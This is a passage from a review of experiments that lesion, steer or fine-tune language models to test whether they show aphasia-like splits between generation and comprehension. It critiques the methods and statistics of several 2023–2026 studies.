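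Lesions chosen because they impaired generation therefore also lowered scores on a test that includes comprehension. This is weak evidence against a clean separation between the two abilities. The researchers selected heads only by their effect on generation, without favoring those that spared comprehension. They didn't search for heads whose loss spoils short answers but leaves stories intact. The score also mixes comprehension with repetition, and a model that can no longer write properly will fail short-answer questions even if it understands them.

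In the same study, Llama-2-13B-chat with 101 heads disabled could produce only fragments such as "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me.", yet it still answered yes when asked whether it knew the story of Cinderella. This apparent dissociation is weak evidence, partly because the researchers selected for it. If a model had answered yes before the damage, they kept a damaged retelling only if the model still answered yes afterwards. A single yes is also very little evidence of comprehension.

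A more promising idea comes from their check on when the damage takes effect. They let the disabled heads work normally while the model processed the prompt, and disabled them only while it wrote its answer. In 53 of 54 cases, the answer no longer showed the chosen kind of breakdown. Most of these lesions therefore seem to need to act while the model is processing the prompt, even though the researchers had picked them for their effects on writing. (The answers may still have been poor, since the check shows only that an automatic classifier no longer put them in the chosen category.)

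An experimenter could use this kind of timing to test the division directly by disabling the same heads only during the prompt in one run and only during the answer in another, which no surgeon could do to a patient. This wouldn't completely separate reading from writing, because a model also processes each word of its own answer before writing the next. The separation should be clearest with a long passage and a short answer, or a short request and a long story.

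*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) suggests using models known to lack something by design instead of lesioning them. For example, comparing models trained only on text with models trained on speech might show whether readers have separate routes through spelling and sound. The paper argues that such an absence, unlike an injury, is exact and reproducible. But models with different designs usually differ in their training as well, so the comparison loses the main advantage of ablation, which is that both copies start out identical. The approach also offers no obvious way to test for generation without comprehension, because no standard design leaves out what a model needs to process a passage while keeping what it needs to write one.

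A better test could still include small base models if the experimenter replaced questions with continuations. Suppose a model writes, or reads, "Ann moved the ring from the drawer to the safe." The experimenter adds "To find the ring, Tom should open the" and compares the probabilities of "safe" and "drawer". The model only has to continue the text, as it was trained to do, and it is scored in a later context than the one in which it wrote the sentence. A lesion could then leave the model able to write such sentences but unable to use the information in them, a result that was impossible in the withdrawn test.

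## Lesioned models compared with people who have aphasia

Clinicians classify aphasia by how fluently people speak, how well they understand others and how well they repeat what they hear. A model with the full profile of Wernicke's aphasia would therefore write fluently but comprehend badly. GPT-4 seemed to do something close to this when it made its mistake about the house story. Some researchers report that lesions can make models resemble people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. But they usually label a damaged model by the text it generates, so a "Wernicke-like" model may comprehend no worse than a "Broca-like" one.

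### Lesions chosen from patients' transcripts

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, make the boldest claim. They lesioned OLMo, an ordinary transformer, and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. In each of OLMoE's 16 layers, 64 small networks known as experts replace the usual feed-forward network, and a router chooses eight of them for each token. The method has four steps:

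1. Fine-tune one copy of the model on 313 samples of speech from people with Broca's aphasia and another on 63 samples from people with Wernicke's aphasia. The samples come from AphasiaBank, a collection of transcribed speech.
2. Score each unit (an expert in OLMoE, a neuron or group of neurons in OLMo) by how much it contributed to that training. For every weight in the unit, multiply the weight by its gradient at each training step, drop the sign and add up the results.
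3. Disable the highest-scoring units, either by zeroing their output or by overwriting their weights with random numbers.
4. Give the damaged model a text version of the Western Aphasia Battery, a clinical test of spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming.

Wang and colleagues report that these lesions lowered the scores more systematically than random lesions of the same size, and that disabling more units lowered the scores further.

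This is evidence that the chosen units matter, but not that losing them causes a particular type of aphasia. Step 2 finds units that help a model learn to imitate patients, and losing the ability to imitate a deficit is different from having one. The score also favours units with large weights and gradients, so random units are a weak comparison, as they were for AlKhamissi and colleagues' language units. Comparing the two targeted lesions with each other would be more informative. If they reproduce the clinical types, the Wernicke lesion should harm comprehension more than the Broca lesion does, and the Broca lesion should harm speech more.

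The main outcome measure, the Aphasia Quotient, can't show a dissociation between comprehension and speech because it adds the four subtest scores together. Under the standard weighting, spontaneous speech provides 40 of the 100 points, and comprehension and the other two subtests provide 20 each. A model that loses only its comprehension points and a model that loses only half its speech points both score 80. Only the separate subtest scores could distinguish them.

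Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier on transcripts from 11 people to tell the two types apart, but they applied it to the fine-tuned models. Its results can confirm that fine-tuning taught the models two styles, but they aren't evidence about the lesions.

A different team, led by Chengcheng Wang, had compared damaged models with patients more directly in 2025. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* reports a re-run of that method. The researchers zeroed 1 per cent of the weights in a matrix, let the model answer a prompt, and labelled the lesion with the group of speakers whose transcripts the answer most resembled. This method always picks the closest group, even when the text resembles none of them. One lesion that it assigned to Broca's aphasia made Pythia-6.9B answer a request for sandwich instructions with "Click Here To Buy Now!" It also assigned a story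 written by the undamaged Pythia-1.4B to Broca's aphasia.

### Scoring symptoms instead of types

The researchers behind *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* avoided this problem by recording symptoms. They used the Text Aphasia Battery, which adapts a short clinical test to systems that only read and write. Their version had 20 prompts, five for each of four subtests:

- Connected text, such as "Tell me about your first job".
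- Word comprehension, such as picking the animal with a mane from six words.
- Sentence comprehension, such as "Do you cut grass with an axe?"
- Repetition of a word or sentence.

Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each output for 21 symptoms, including unclear meaning, made-up words and missing function words such as "the" and "of".

The researchers lesioned five models of about 1 billion parameters each, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. In each layer, they damaged one of seven weight matrices at a time. Four belong to attention. The query and key matrices determine which positions a head draws on, and the value and output matrices determine what information it carries over from them. The other three (gate, up and down) make up the feed-forward layer. The researchers set 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of a matrix's weights to zero, which gave 112,426 scored outputs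 from damaged models.

Attention and feed-forward lesions did about equal harm, with at least one symptom appearing in 56.8 per cent of outputs after attention lesions and 59.4 per cent after feed-forward lesions. The mix of symptoms differed more reliably. Unclear meaning was 2.7 percentage points more common after feed-forward damage, and drifting off topic was 1.4 points more common. One model with a damaged gate matrix answered a comprehension question mostly by repeating the word "the".

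To measure the overall difference, the researchers squared the difference in each symptom's rate, added the squares and took the square root. The result was 3.73 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.45 to 5.66), about the same as the typical effect of increasing the damage by one step, such as from 50 to 75 per cent. Unclear meaning alone accounts for more than half of the sum of squares (2.72²/3.73² = 0.53). Given one lesion's symptoms, a classifier correctly identified whether the lesion was in attention or feed-forward weights only 55 per cent of the time on models it hadn't trained on, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

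It is more certain that attention and feed-forward damage produce different symptom profiles than how those profiles differ. When a second model, Gemma 4, scored a subset of the outputs, its scores also showed a difference of similar size. But its pattern of symptoms tended to be opposite to Gemini's, with a cosine similarity of −0.38. The paper's summary links attention damage to problems with fluency, but in its table, false starts, a fluency symptom, are 0.98 points more common after feed-forward damage.

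The experiment can't show whether any lesion harmed comprehension but spared connected text, because the scores record symptoms, not whether answers are correct. For example, a damaged model that answers "Yes" to the question about cutting grass with an axe has made a comprehension error in normal English. Attention and feed-forward lesions differed by 4.12 points on the connected-text prompts and 3.84 points on the others. These differences are similar, so there is no sign that one kind of matrix supports writing and the other supports answering, though this is weak evidence against such a division.

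### Depth and model size

The symptoms also depend on which layers are damaged. Missing function words and shortened sentences were most common after damage to the earliest layers, and unclear meaning occurred mostly after damage to the first half of the model. False starts and errors that resemble slips of sound were most common after damage about 60 per cent of the way through. Damage beyond about 70 per cent had almost no effect. The researchers tentatively suggest that models set grammar and meaning early so that later layers can determine the wording.

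That explanation depends on some rare symptoms. The depth chart rescales every symptom to its own peak, so a rare symptom looks as prominent as a common one. The average sound-like symptom appeared in only 0.2 per cent of damaged outputs.

Disabling a matrix in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B produced no detectable symptoms, probably because the larger model had enough spare capacity elsewhere to compensate. When the researchers damaged several layers at once, zeroing 25 per cent of the gate weights caused repetition loops in 41 per cent of outputs, while the same damage to key weights caused them in 2 per cent. The lack of symptoms after single-layer damage therefore doesn't show that the layer was unused, and self-repair creates the same problem for other ablations.

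The researchers measured comprehension in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with 70 items that each required a choice between two sentences. Zeroing 75 per cent of the gate weights in layer 7 lowered accuracy by 52.5 percentage points on grammar and 30 points on meaning. Without matching scores for the model's own writing, the results show at most a dissociation within comprehension.

### Damaged models and patients in the same terms

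The researchers scored 6,000 AphasiaBank responses for the same symptoms. A thousand came from healthy speakers, and the rest came from people with one of five types of aphasia.

| Symptom | AphasiaBank speakers | Lesioned models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

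The models' most common problems seem mostly to predate the lesions. On connected text, the average rate of repetition loops, stock phrases and off-topic answers was 33.4 per cent in lesioned models and 32.3 per cent in intact ones. Small base models often repeat themselves under greedy decoding, and many of the lesions were mild. The lesioned models' text resembles the language of people with aphasia poorly, partly because the average lesion changed it very little.

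Symptoms also combined differently in models than in people. In a subset of texts that speech and language specialists had annotated, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, but only three did in models. Of the 306 human texts, 50 fitted a template for one of the classical types of aphasia, while none of the 255 model texts did.

Another check uses the probability a model assigns to people's speech instead of symptom scores. If a lesion makes a model more like a patient, patients' speech should become more probable relative to healthy people's speech. The test used 50 responses from each group and a Gemma model with one of two matrices disabled in layer 10. Patients' speech was less probable than healthy speech by 0.56 standard deviations before the damage, and by 0.52 or 0.54 afterwards, depending on the matrix. Both kinds of speech became more probable, apparently because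 the damaged model assigned higher probability to very common words. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that damaging a language model generally makes it aphasic, though the test covered only two lesions.

The researchers conclude that aphasia symptoms reflect how the human brain is organised, rather than what any damaged language system would produce. They did find some resemblances. When they compared types of aphasia with damage to types of matrix, the match between anomic aphasia (mainly trouble finding words) and damage to the key matrices was the only one to survive correction for the number of comparisons.

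### Searching for a lesion that gives the right label

*Language Impairment as a Lens* took the opposite approach and searched for lesions that produce the classical types of aphasia. These lesions spoiled models' retellings of Cinderella or their instructions for making a sandwich. To guide the search, the researchers trained a classifier on 2,584 AphasiaBank transcripts and 259 broken outputs from damaged models. It sorts text into healthy speech, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, a combined class for conduction and anomic aphasia, and "model scrambles", which are machine failures such as strings of stray brackets.

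The search for a Broca-like lesion works like this:

1. Disable each attention head on its own, and rank the heads by how probable the classifier considers Broca's aphasia for the resulting text.
2. Disable the top head, then the top two, then the top three, until that probability exceeds 0.5.
3. Restore heads that turn out to be unnecessary, as long as the probability stays above 0.5.

The researchers ran this search for 11 models, two tasks and three targets (Broca's, Wernicke's or any aphasia), and 54 of the 66 searches succeeded. All 22 searches for any aphasia worked, as did 15 of 22 for Broca's and 17 of 22 for Wernicke's. The lesions ranged from a single head to 578 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-6.9B. Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90 per cent of the lesioned models' answers, so the successes weren't simply due to classifier errors that a specialist would spot.

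But a search this long can find a lesion with almost any effect. Suppose that one disruption in 100 produces text classified as Broca-like. If the disruptions are independent, trying 300 of them gives a 95 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The third step alone could use 15,000 answers. Because the search stops at the threshold, most of the final lesions are also fragile, and restoring any one head brings the classifier's probability back to 0.5 or below.

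The classifier also makes errors that a search for lesions can find. It seems to treat brevity as a sign of Broca's aphasia. One of the successful Broca-like lesions made Pythia-6.9B answer the request for sandwich instructions with "You have to ask for it!", a complete and grammatical sentence. Several of the other search methods that the researchers tried ended with the answer "I don't know, but it's a good one!" The classifier also recognised only 38 per cent of the transcripts from people with Wernicke's aphasia that had no duplicate in the training data.

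The researchers tested the models with Broca-like and Wernicke-like lesions on prompts that the search had never used: the other narrative task and the five connected-text prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery. Only 1 of 184 scored answers showed the intended aphasia type. A person with Broca's aphasia has it whatever the topic, but the labels given to these models describe individual answers rather than a lasting condition.

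The damage itself did carry over to connected text, where a language model acting as judge found more symptoms after 50 of the 54 lesions. The median rose from 0 to 2.7 out of 19 symptoms per answer.

### Heads that both types of lesion share

The Broca-like and Wernicke-like lesions of the same model and task shared a median of 54 per cent of the smaller lesion's heads. Across 13 pairs of lesions, they shared 517 heads, compared with about 165 expected by chance. The researchers take this as evidence that the two types are entangled and don't have separate circuits.

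The heads selected for the two types of aphasia do overlap, but the method makes this likely. An intact model's text has almost no chance of receiving either label, so disabling a head tends to raise both probabilities if it damages the text. The head rankings for the two types were nearly the same, with a median correlation of 0.93. Ties add to the overlap. In Llama-2-13B-chat, disabling any one of 1,305 of the 1,600 heads left the Cinderella story unchanged, and both searches add tied heads in the same order. After excluding heads that tied in both rankings, the researchers still found 383 shared heads, compared with 156 expected by chance.

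Two searches for damaging heads will often find the same ones, even if the model also contains more specialised heads. The Broca and Wernicke labels both come from generated text, so even completely separate lesions wouldn't distinguish generation from comprehension.

### Whether the types differ in comprehension

The Text Aphasia Battery's 15 short-answer items give a more direct test. In people, Broca's aphasia leaves comprehension relatively intact and Wernicke's doesn't. Averaging the paper's scores for the individual lesions gives the opposite pattern:

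| Type of text after the lesion | Number of lesions | Correct before (of 15) | Correct after (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broca-like | 15 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Wernicke-like | 17 | 9.2 | 4.8 |

In the 13 cases that compare both lesions in the same model on the same task, the model got fewer answers right with the Broca-like lesion than with the Wernicke-like one in nine, more in two, and the same number in two. The Broca-like lesion was also larger in six of those nine cases, which may explain part of the difference. Five of the 15 items test repetition, which is poor in both types of aphasia. Still, nothing in these results suggests that models producing Wernicke-like text have especially poor comprehension.

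Models from the Qwen3.5 family, which did best when intact, lost an average of 4.0 of the five repetition items, 2.8 of the five sentence questions and 2.1 of the five word questions. Repetition accounts for nearly half of these losses and the two sets of comprehension questions account for the rest, so the overall fall in short-answer scores isn't only a failure to copy.

That fall counts against a clean division between writing and answering, but individual lesions are more varied. Some pairs even cross, with one model doing better at short answers and the other at connected text:

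| Model | Lesion | Short answers correct (of 15) | Connected texts judged impaired (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | None | 7 | 0 |
| | Any aphasia, 23 heads | 2 | 0 |
| | Broca-like, 42 heads | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | None | 14 | 0 |
| | Any aphasia, 208 heads | 8 | 2 |
| | Wernicke-like, 106 heads | 11 | 5 |

All four lesions come from the Cinderella task. The two Llama lesions form a double dissociation between connected text and short answers by the usual definition, and they also pass Shallice's test. This is probably the closest any lesion experiment comes to separating generation from comprehension.

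This pair of lesions is still weak evidence. Nobody predicted it, and with 54 lesions to compare, some pairs are likely to show opposite patterns by chance. Even for a pair chosen in advance, a gap as large as 2 against 7 correct out of 15 would arise by chance about one time in nine if the answers were independent. The first lesion also hadn't spared writing in general, because the search had selected it for spoiling the Cinderella story. The second didn't clearly spare comprehension, since every Llama-2 lesion reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions about world history from about 70 per cent to between 20 and 27 per cent, close to guessing among four options. The pair would be worth retesting with several hundred new questions and stories, alongside random lesions of 23 and 42 heads.

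### Steering an intact model

The researchers also used steering to produce aphasia-like text without disabling any part of the model. They had the model process patients' transcripts as if they were its own answers, and averaged its activations at a given layer. They did the same with healthy speakers' transcripts and subtracted that average from the patients' average. The difference is a direction in the model's activations, which they added at that layer while the model processed a new prompt and wrote its answer.

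Steering carried over to new prompts much better than the lesions did. The classifier found the intended type in 67 of 153 steered answers to prompts not used to choose the layer and strength, compared with 1 of 139 for lesions in the same models. Two experts also labelled the steered answers. At least one of them recognised Broca's aphasia in 44 of the 76 answers steered towards it, but in only 13 of the 77 steered towards Wernicke's. At least one recognised Wernicke's aphasia in 44 of the 77 answers steered towards it and in 9 of the 76 steered towards Broca's.

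One reason may be that steering involves much less searching. The researchers chose among 64 combinations of eight layers and eight strengths, so they had fewer chances to find one that worked by chance. The directions also summarise transcripts from many speakers, whereas the search for lesions depended on a single answer from the model.

Steering worked even though the two directions were very similar, with a median cosine similarity between 0.79 and 0.90 in every model and task. Two directions of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.85 still differ by a vector of length √(2 − 2 × 0.85), or 0.55, which is more than half as long as either. Some similarity is also expected, because both directions start from the same healthy average and lead towards halting or confused speech. When the researchers removed the part common to all aphasia, the remaining parts pointed away from each other.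 The remaining Wernicke part alone produced the Wernicke label in all 22 combinations of model and task.

Steering shows that these models represent the difference between the two styles of speech, but not that either style results from the loss of a component. A healthy actor can learn to sound like someone with Wernicke's aphasia and still understand speech normally. The researchers tested the steered models only on narratives and connected text, so the results don't show whether steering affects comprehension.

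They also tried to reverse the lesions by removing the matching direction from the damaged models. In 53 of 54 cases the text no longer had the target label, but in 52 of those it had become a model scramble. Removing a random direction had the same effect on 50 or 51 of the lesions. The disappearance of the classifier's label is poor evidence of recovery because the label is easy to disturb.

### Naming pictures without any phonology

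Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, use a model's errors as evidence about people. According to a leading theory of how people name pictures, a speaker first selects a word by its meaning and then assembles its sounds. Damage to the first stage should produce errors such as "dog" for "cat", and damage to the second should produce errors such as "mat" for "cat". But psychologists use the same errors both to define the two stages and to argue that they are separate, and the computer models that support the theory had two stages built in.

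Yang and colleagues used LLaVA 1.6, a language model with an image encoder. It was not designed as a theory of naming. Words compete in the model through token probabilities, but it has no stage that assembles sounds. The researchers predicted that its errors would resemble patients' errors in meaning but not their errors in sound.

Yang and colleagues damaged the model by multiplying some of the weights in one layer by random numbers. They varied the layer, the share of units affected and the amount of noise, and collected about 37 million naming attempts. Eighty-eight people with aphasia after a stroke named the 175 pictures of the Philadelphia Naming Test. For each kind of response, the researchers then correlated the model's rates with the patients' rates across the pictures. This is stricter than comparing overall proportions, because a model could make as many semantic errors as a patient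 but on different pictures.

Six of the eight kinds of response matched, including correct answers, semantic errors and unrelated words, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.50. The two that didn't match were real words that sound like the target, such as "mat" for "cat" (0.11), and invented words that don't resemble the target (0.08).

This fits the prediction, but less neatly than Yang and colleagues suggest. They summarise it as "six categories should align and two should not", but they also classed two of those six, nonwords and failures to respond, as ambiguous. Nonwords matched even though their definition depends on sound. With 175 pictures, a correlation of 0.11 has a 95 per cent margin of roughly 0.15 on either side, so sound-alike words may still match weakly.

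The effects of layer depth are also inconsistent across experiments. In an earlier picture-naming study by the same group, damage to middle layers led to semantic errors, and damage to late layers led to invented words. In *Artificial Aphasias*, invented words came mostly from damage to early layers. Which layers produce a given type of error when damaged may therefore depend on the model, the task and the kind of damage.

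Even the matches don't show that people and LLaVA choose words in the same way. Hard-to-recognise pictures and rare words could cause trouble for almost any system that names pictures. Suppose this shared difficulty accounts for half the variation in the patients' error rates and half in the model's, and the other halves are unrelated. The two sets of rates would then correlate at 0.5, the highest figure Yang and colleagues found, even if the errors arose in different ways.

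The mismatch for sound-alike words is harder to explain by general difficulty, so it is better evidence that patients have a source of error that LLaVA lacks. To show that the matching errors share a mechanism, an experimenter would have to control for word frequency and picture clarity and still find the correlations. It would also help to add noise to an ordinary image classifier, which chooses from a fixed list of labels and has no language model. If the classifier made semantic errors on the same pictures as the patients, the match between LLaVA and the patients would mostly reflect which objects look alike.

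## Fine-tuning one ability and measuring the other

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of chosen examples, so unlike a lesion it can strengthen an ability. If fine-tuning a model to write stories doesn't improve its answers to questions about them, and fine-tuning it to answer the questions doesn't improve its stories, generation and comprehension may have separate components. If fine-tuning one ability also improves the other, they share something.

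Training one ability might also make the other worse, which can be mistaken for evidence that the two are separate. If they used entirely different weights, training one could not harm the other. The harm therefore suggests that they compete for the same weights, or that both depend on something the training disturbed, such as the habit of answering in a certain format.

Fine-tuning is weaker evidence than a lesion, partly because it can add new mechanisms, which violates subtractivity. It can also change when a model uses an ability without changing the ability itself. For example, a chatbot trained to refuse requests for poems may still be able to write one.

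### Training a model to agree with itself

Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, measured how often a model's judgements match its own answers. For example, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15.

A model that approved every answer would appear perfectly consistent, so the researchers asked for both right and wrong answers in some tasks and shuffled the order of two options in others. Guessing would therefore score 50 per cent. GPT-4 was consistent 76 per cent of the time across five tasks, from 95 per cent on trivia to 52 per cent on writing in line with an assigned persona. Alpaca-30B, a weaker open model, scored 60 per cent across six tasks.

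These figures mix errors in generation with errors in judgement. If a model tries to write a wrong sum but accidentally writes a right one, then marks it as right, the pair counts as inconsistent even though the judgement was correct.

The researchers then fine-tuned Alpaca-30B on the pairs in which its answer and judgement agreed. After three rounds, consistency rose from 65 to 94 per cent. The starting figure is higher here because the model could write out its steps on the arithmetic tasks. Averaged over the six tasks, the score for generating rose from 64 to 74 per cent and the score for judging rose from 80 to 88 per cent. When the researchers instead trained the model on all the pairs, including those that disagreed, consistency was 63 per cent.

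Both abilities improved, but Li and colleagues had trained both, so the gains don't show that either one helped the other. On trivia and on rewriting text in a different style, judging improved while generation did no better than with unfiltered training. The researchers suggest that when one ability is much stronger, the pairs that agree mostly reflect that ability and can improve only the weaker one. This wouldn't require shared components, because examples that reflect one ability could be used to train the other even if the two were separate.

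### Facts that models recognise before they can name them

*The Future of Facts* avoids this problem by training on neither task. The researchers fine-tuned eight models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, with each fact worded ten ways. The training data included no questions. The researchers then asked the models either to name the cure or to judge a proposed one.

Models learned to judge whether an answer was correct before they could name the answer themselves. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to name the answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly and levelled off. When the researchers replaced the original answers with new ones, the models named the new answer but accepted both the new and the old one as correct.

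A single store of facts could produce all of this. Suppose that each answer has a strength between 0 and 1, that a model accepts any answer above 0.3, and that it names only the strongest answer, and only if that is above 0.6:

| | Strength of old answer | Strength of new answer | Model names | Model accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0.4 | 0 | neither | old |
| After full training | 0.8 | 0 | old | old |
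| After unrelated training | 0.4 | 0 | neither | old |
| After an update | 0.5 | 0.9 | new | both |

The dissociation is also only one-way, because no experiment produced a model that could name facts it couldn't recognise. Naming may just need a stronger memory than recognising does, much as Lashley's complex maze needed more cortex than his simple one.

The gap also appears in a much larger model. When asked about basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50 per cent of the time, accepted 80 per cent of correct scores and rejected 88 per cent of wrong ones.

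### Facts learned in one direction

Fine-tuning can also produce a very clean double dissociation. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities. For 30 of the facts, the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30, the description always came first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, and the researchers then asked about it in both directions:

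| Order in training | Correct when asked for the description | Correct when asked for the name |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 0.1% | 96.7% |

When the order was reversed, the model didn't give the right name a higher probability than a random one, so the answer format can't explain the failures.

But this double dissociation isn't evidence of two separate abilities. Both tasks are generation, and the same model could write both names and descriptions. It could also reverse a fact that appeared in its prompt, but it couldn't recall particular facts in the opposite direction from its training. A student who revises chemistry for one exam and history for another would also show a double dissociation, but that wouldn't mean the student has separate exam-taking abilities. Any experiment that trains two copies of a model on different material can produce the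 same effect.

Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" changes how a model represents A so that it predicts B, while nothing in that sentence trains the model to predict A from B. Later work supports this:

- *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80 per cent on a reversal task where Llama scored zero.
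- Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, also trained models on reversed text, with names kept intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversed facts.
- Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, hid parts of each sentence and trained models to fill them in. On invented celebrities, this raised accuracy in the untrained direction from about zero to 45 per cent in a version of Gemma 3 and 86 per cent in BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. When training never required a model to predict the name that the test would later ask for, accuracy fell back to zero.

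Coda-Forno and colleagues also found that the models' internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, which they take as evidence of two separate entries. This evidence is weak because they compared states from which the model predicts two different words, so the states would probably differ even if both predictions drew on one entry.

### Lost knowledge and lost access

Neuropsychologists distinguish two ways of losing an ability. In a storage deficit, the knowledge is gone, so the patient should fail on the same items every time. In an access deficit, the knowledge survives but the patient can't always reach it, so failures should vary between attempts and hints should help. In 1966 the psychologists Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone drew a similar distinction for healthy memory, between available and accessible information.

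Even undamaged models seem to have trouble accessing words they know. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, gave six models definitions and asked for the words. The models failed to produce 15 to 29 per cent of the English words in any of 21 attempts, but could usually pick the right word from four options. Compared with simply trying again, being given the correct first letter raised their success rate by about 50 percentage points, and being given a wrong one lowered it.

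For example, Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times when the right word was "unilateralism". When given the hint that the word began with "u", it answered correctly in all 20 attempts.

Xia and colleagues couldn't rule out that the hint helped the model search for a word that fits, rather than retrieve one it had already linked to the definition. Passing the four-option test isn't conclusive either, because when they replaced the right word with a similar but wrong one, the models still chose the substitute 28 to 41 per cent of the time.

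Fine-tuning can also cause access deficits. Kotha and colleagues found that a different prompt could restore capabilities a model seemed to have lost. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, looked inside small models for the cause. They trained a model to count a's in a string of letters, then fine-tuned it to count b's. Every fine-tuning example had one more b than a, so the model could get the answer by counting a's and adding one. When fine-tuning was gentle, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the original ability. The researchers call the part added by fine-tuning a "wrapper".

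They also trained small models to write children's stories, some with plot twists, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists and later retrained them to write twists again. Before this retraining, one of these models and a control model with no earlier training on twists both wrote twists in 12 per cent of their stories. After 30 training steps, the first model wrote them in 56 per cent of its stories and the control in 31 per cent.

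Nearly all the percentages in this comparison are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from only 16 stories. With so few stories, the difference between 56 and 31 per cent could be luck. The training losses are better evidence, because models that had once written twists quickly reached a loss that the control models never reached.

Retraining has an obvious weakness as a test of access, which is that it might teach the ability again. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, found a way around this:

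1. They taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people, such as birthdays and employers, and trained it to answer questions about them.
2. They trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10.
3. They briefly retrained it on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half.

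Accuracy on the second half returned to nearly 100 per cent when the retraining followed those first 150 steps, and to 96 per cent when it followed the whole second stage. A model can't learn one person's birthday from questions about another, so it must have retained the facts. This is much stronger evidence than recovery on the retrained items would be.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how learning new facts can hide old ones. If the new facts have similar kinds of answers, early training pushes all of the model's internal states in the same direction, towards those answers. The new answers then outrank the old ones, even though the internal states still distinguish the old facts from each other. Changes specific to individual facts build up more slowly and do cause lasting loss.

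During fine-tuning on facts about invented people, OLMo 2 1B's recall of old facts collapsed, recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. During fine-tuning on real products and their manufacturers, recall never recovered. But subtracting one direction from the update to each weight matrix restored recall of most of the old facts, while subtracting a random direction had no effect. A model can therefore still store most of the facts it seems to have permanently lost.

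In all of these experiments, one kind of generated answer masked another. The same could happen between generation and comprehension. A model that answered questions badly after thousands of steps of training on story writing might still understand text but no longer respond to questions by answering them. An experimenter could check this by retraining the model to answer questions about one set of stories and testing it on questions about another.

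### Models that interpret and generate images

Researchers have run more transfer experiments on models that both interpret and generate images, partly because developers hoped the two abilities would strengthen each other. *UMM-JEPA* (2026) summarizes the controlled studies from 2025 and 2026 as showing that training on interpretation improves generation, but that extra training on generation doesn't consistently improve interpretation.

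The direction of transfer also depends on the design of the model. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) compares a model that uses the same weights for everything with one that has partly separate weights for text and images. Training on both tasks together improved interpretation and harmed generation in the first model, but harmed interpretation and improved generation in the second. If transfer can change direction with the architecture, a one-way result is weak evidence about generation and comprehension in general.

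Transfer also depends on what the model learns to generate. *Generation Enhances Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models via Multi-Representation Generation* (2026) describes training models to produce depth maps, which show how far away each part of a scene is, and maps of the boundaries between objects. This training improved their interpretation of images, including judgements of where objects were. Producing a depth map requires much of the same information as answering a question about distance, so this transfer is unsurprising.

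The image experiment closest to the reversal curse concerns what some researchers call "modal aphasia". *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026) recounts that a model fine-tuned to reproduce an image accurately may still be unable to describe it reliably. This looks like generation without comprehension, but the two tests also differ in their output, since one requires a picture and the other text. *What Generation Knows* (2026) notes that many of these models also use different encoders for interpreting and generating images. A text model uses the same tokens for both tasks, so results from image models may not apply to it.

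### Training in both directions on text

A two-way experiment on text would start with three identical copies of a model. The experimenter would train one only on generation and another only on comprehension, leave the third unchanged, and then score all three on both abilities. In a double dissociation, each trained copy would improve at the ability it was trained on and match the untrained copy on the other.

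Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, ran something close to this with mathematics. They trained one copy of each model to solve problems and another to judge whether its own solutions were correct. Both trained for 1,000 steps with the same batch size. The solving scores below are averages over six sets of problems, and the judging scores come from solutions written by a different model:

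| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Judging* | | | |
| Untrained | 45.6% | 59.8% | 64.5% |
| Trained to solve | 46.0% | 55.2% | 68.8% |
| Trained to judge | 62.3% | 65.7% | 69.5% |
| *Solving* | | | |
| Trained to solve | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Trained to judge | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to judge improves solving, but learning to solve doesn't improve judging. The second claim fits the two smaller models but not the largest, the 7B model. Practice at solving raised that model's judging score by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from practice at judging.

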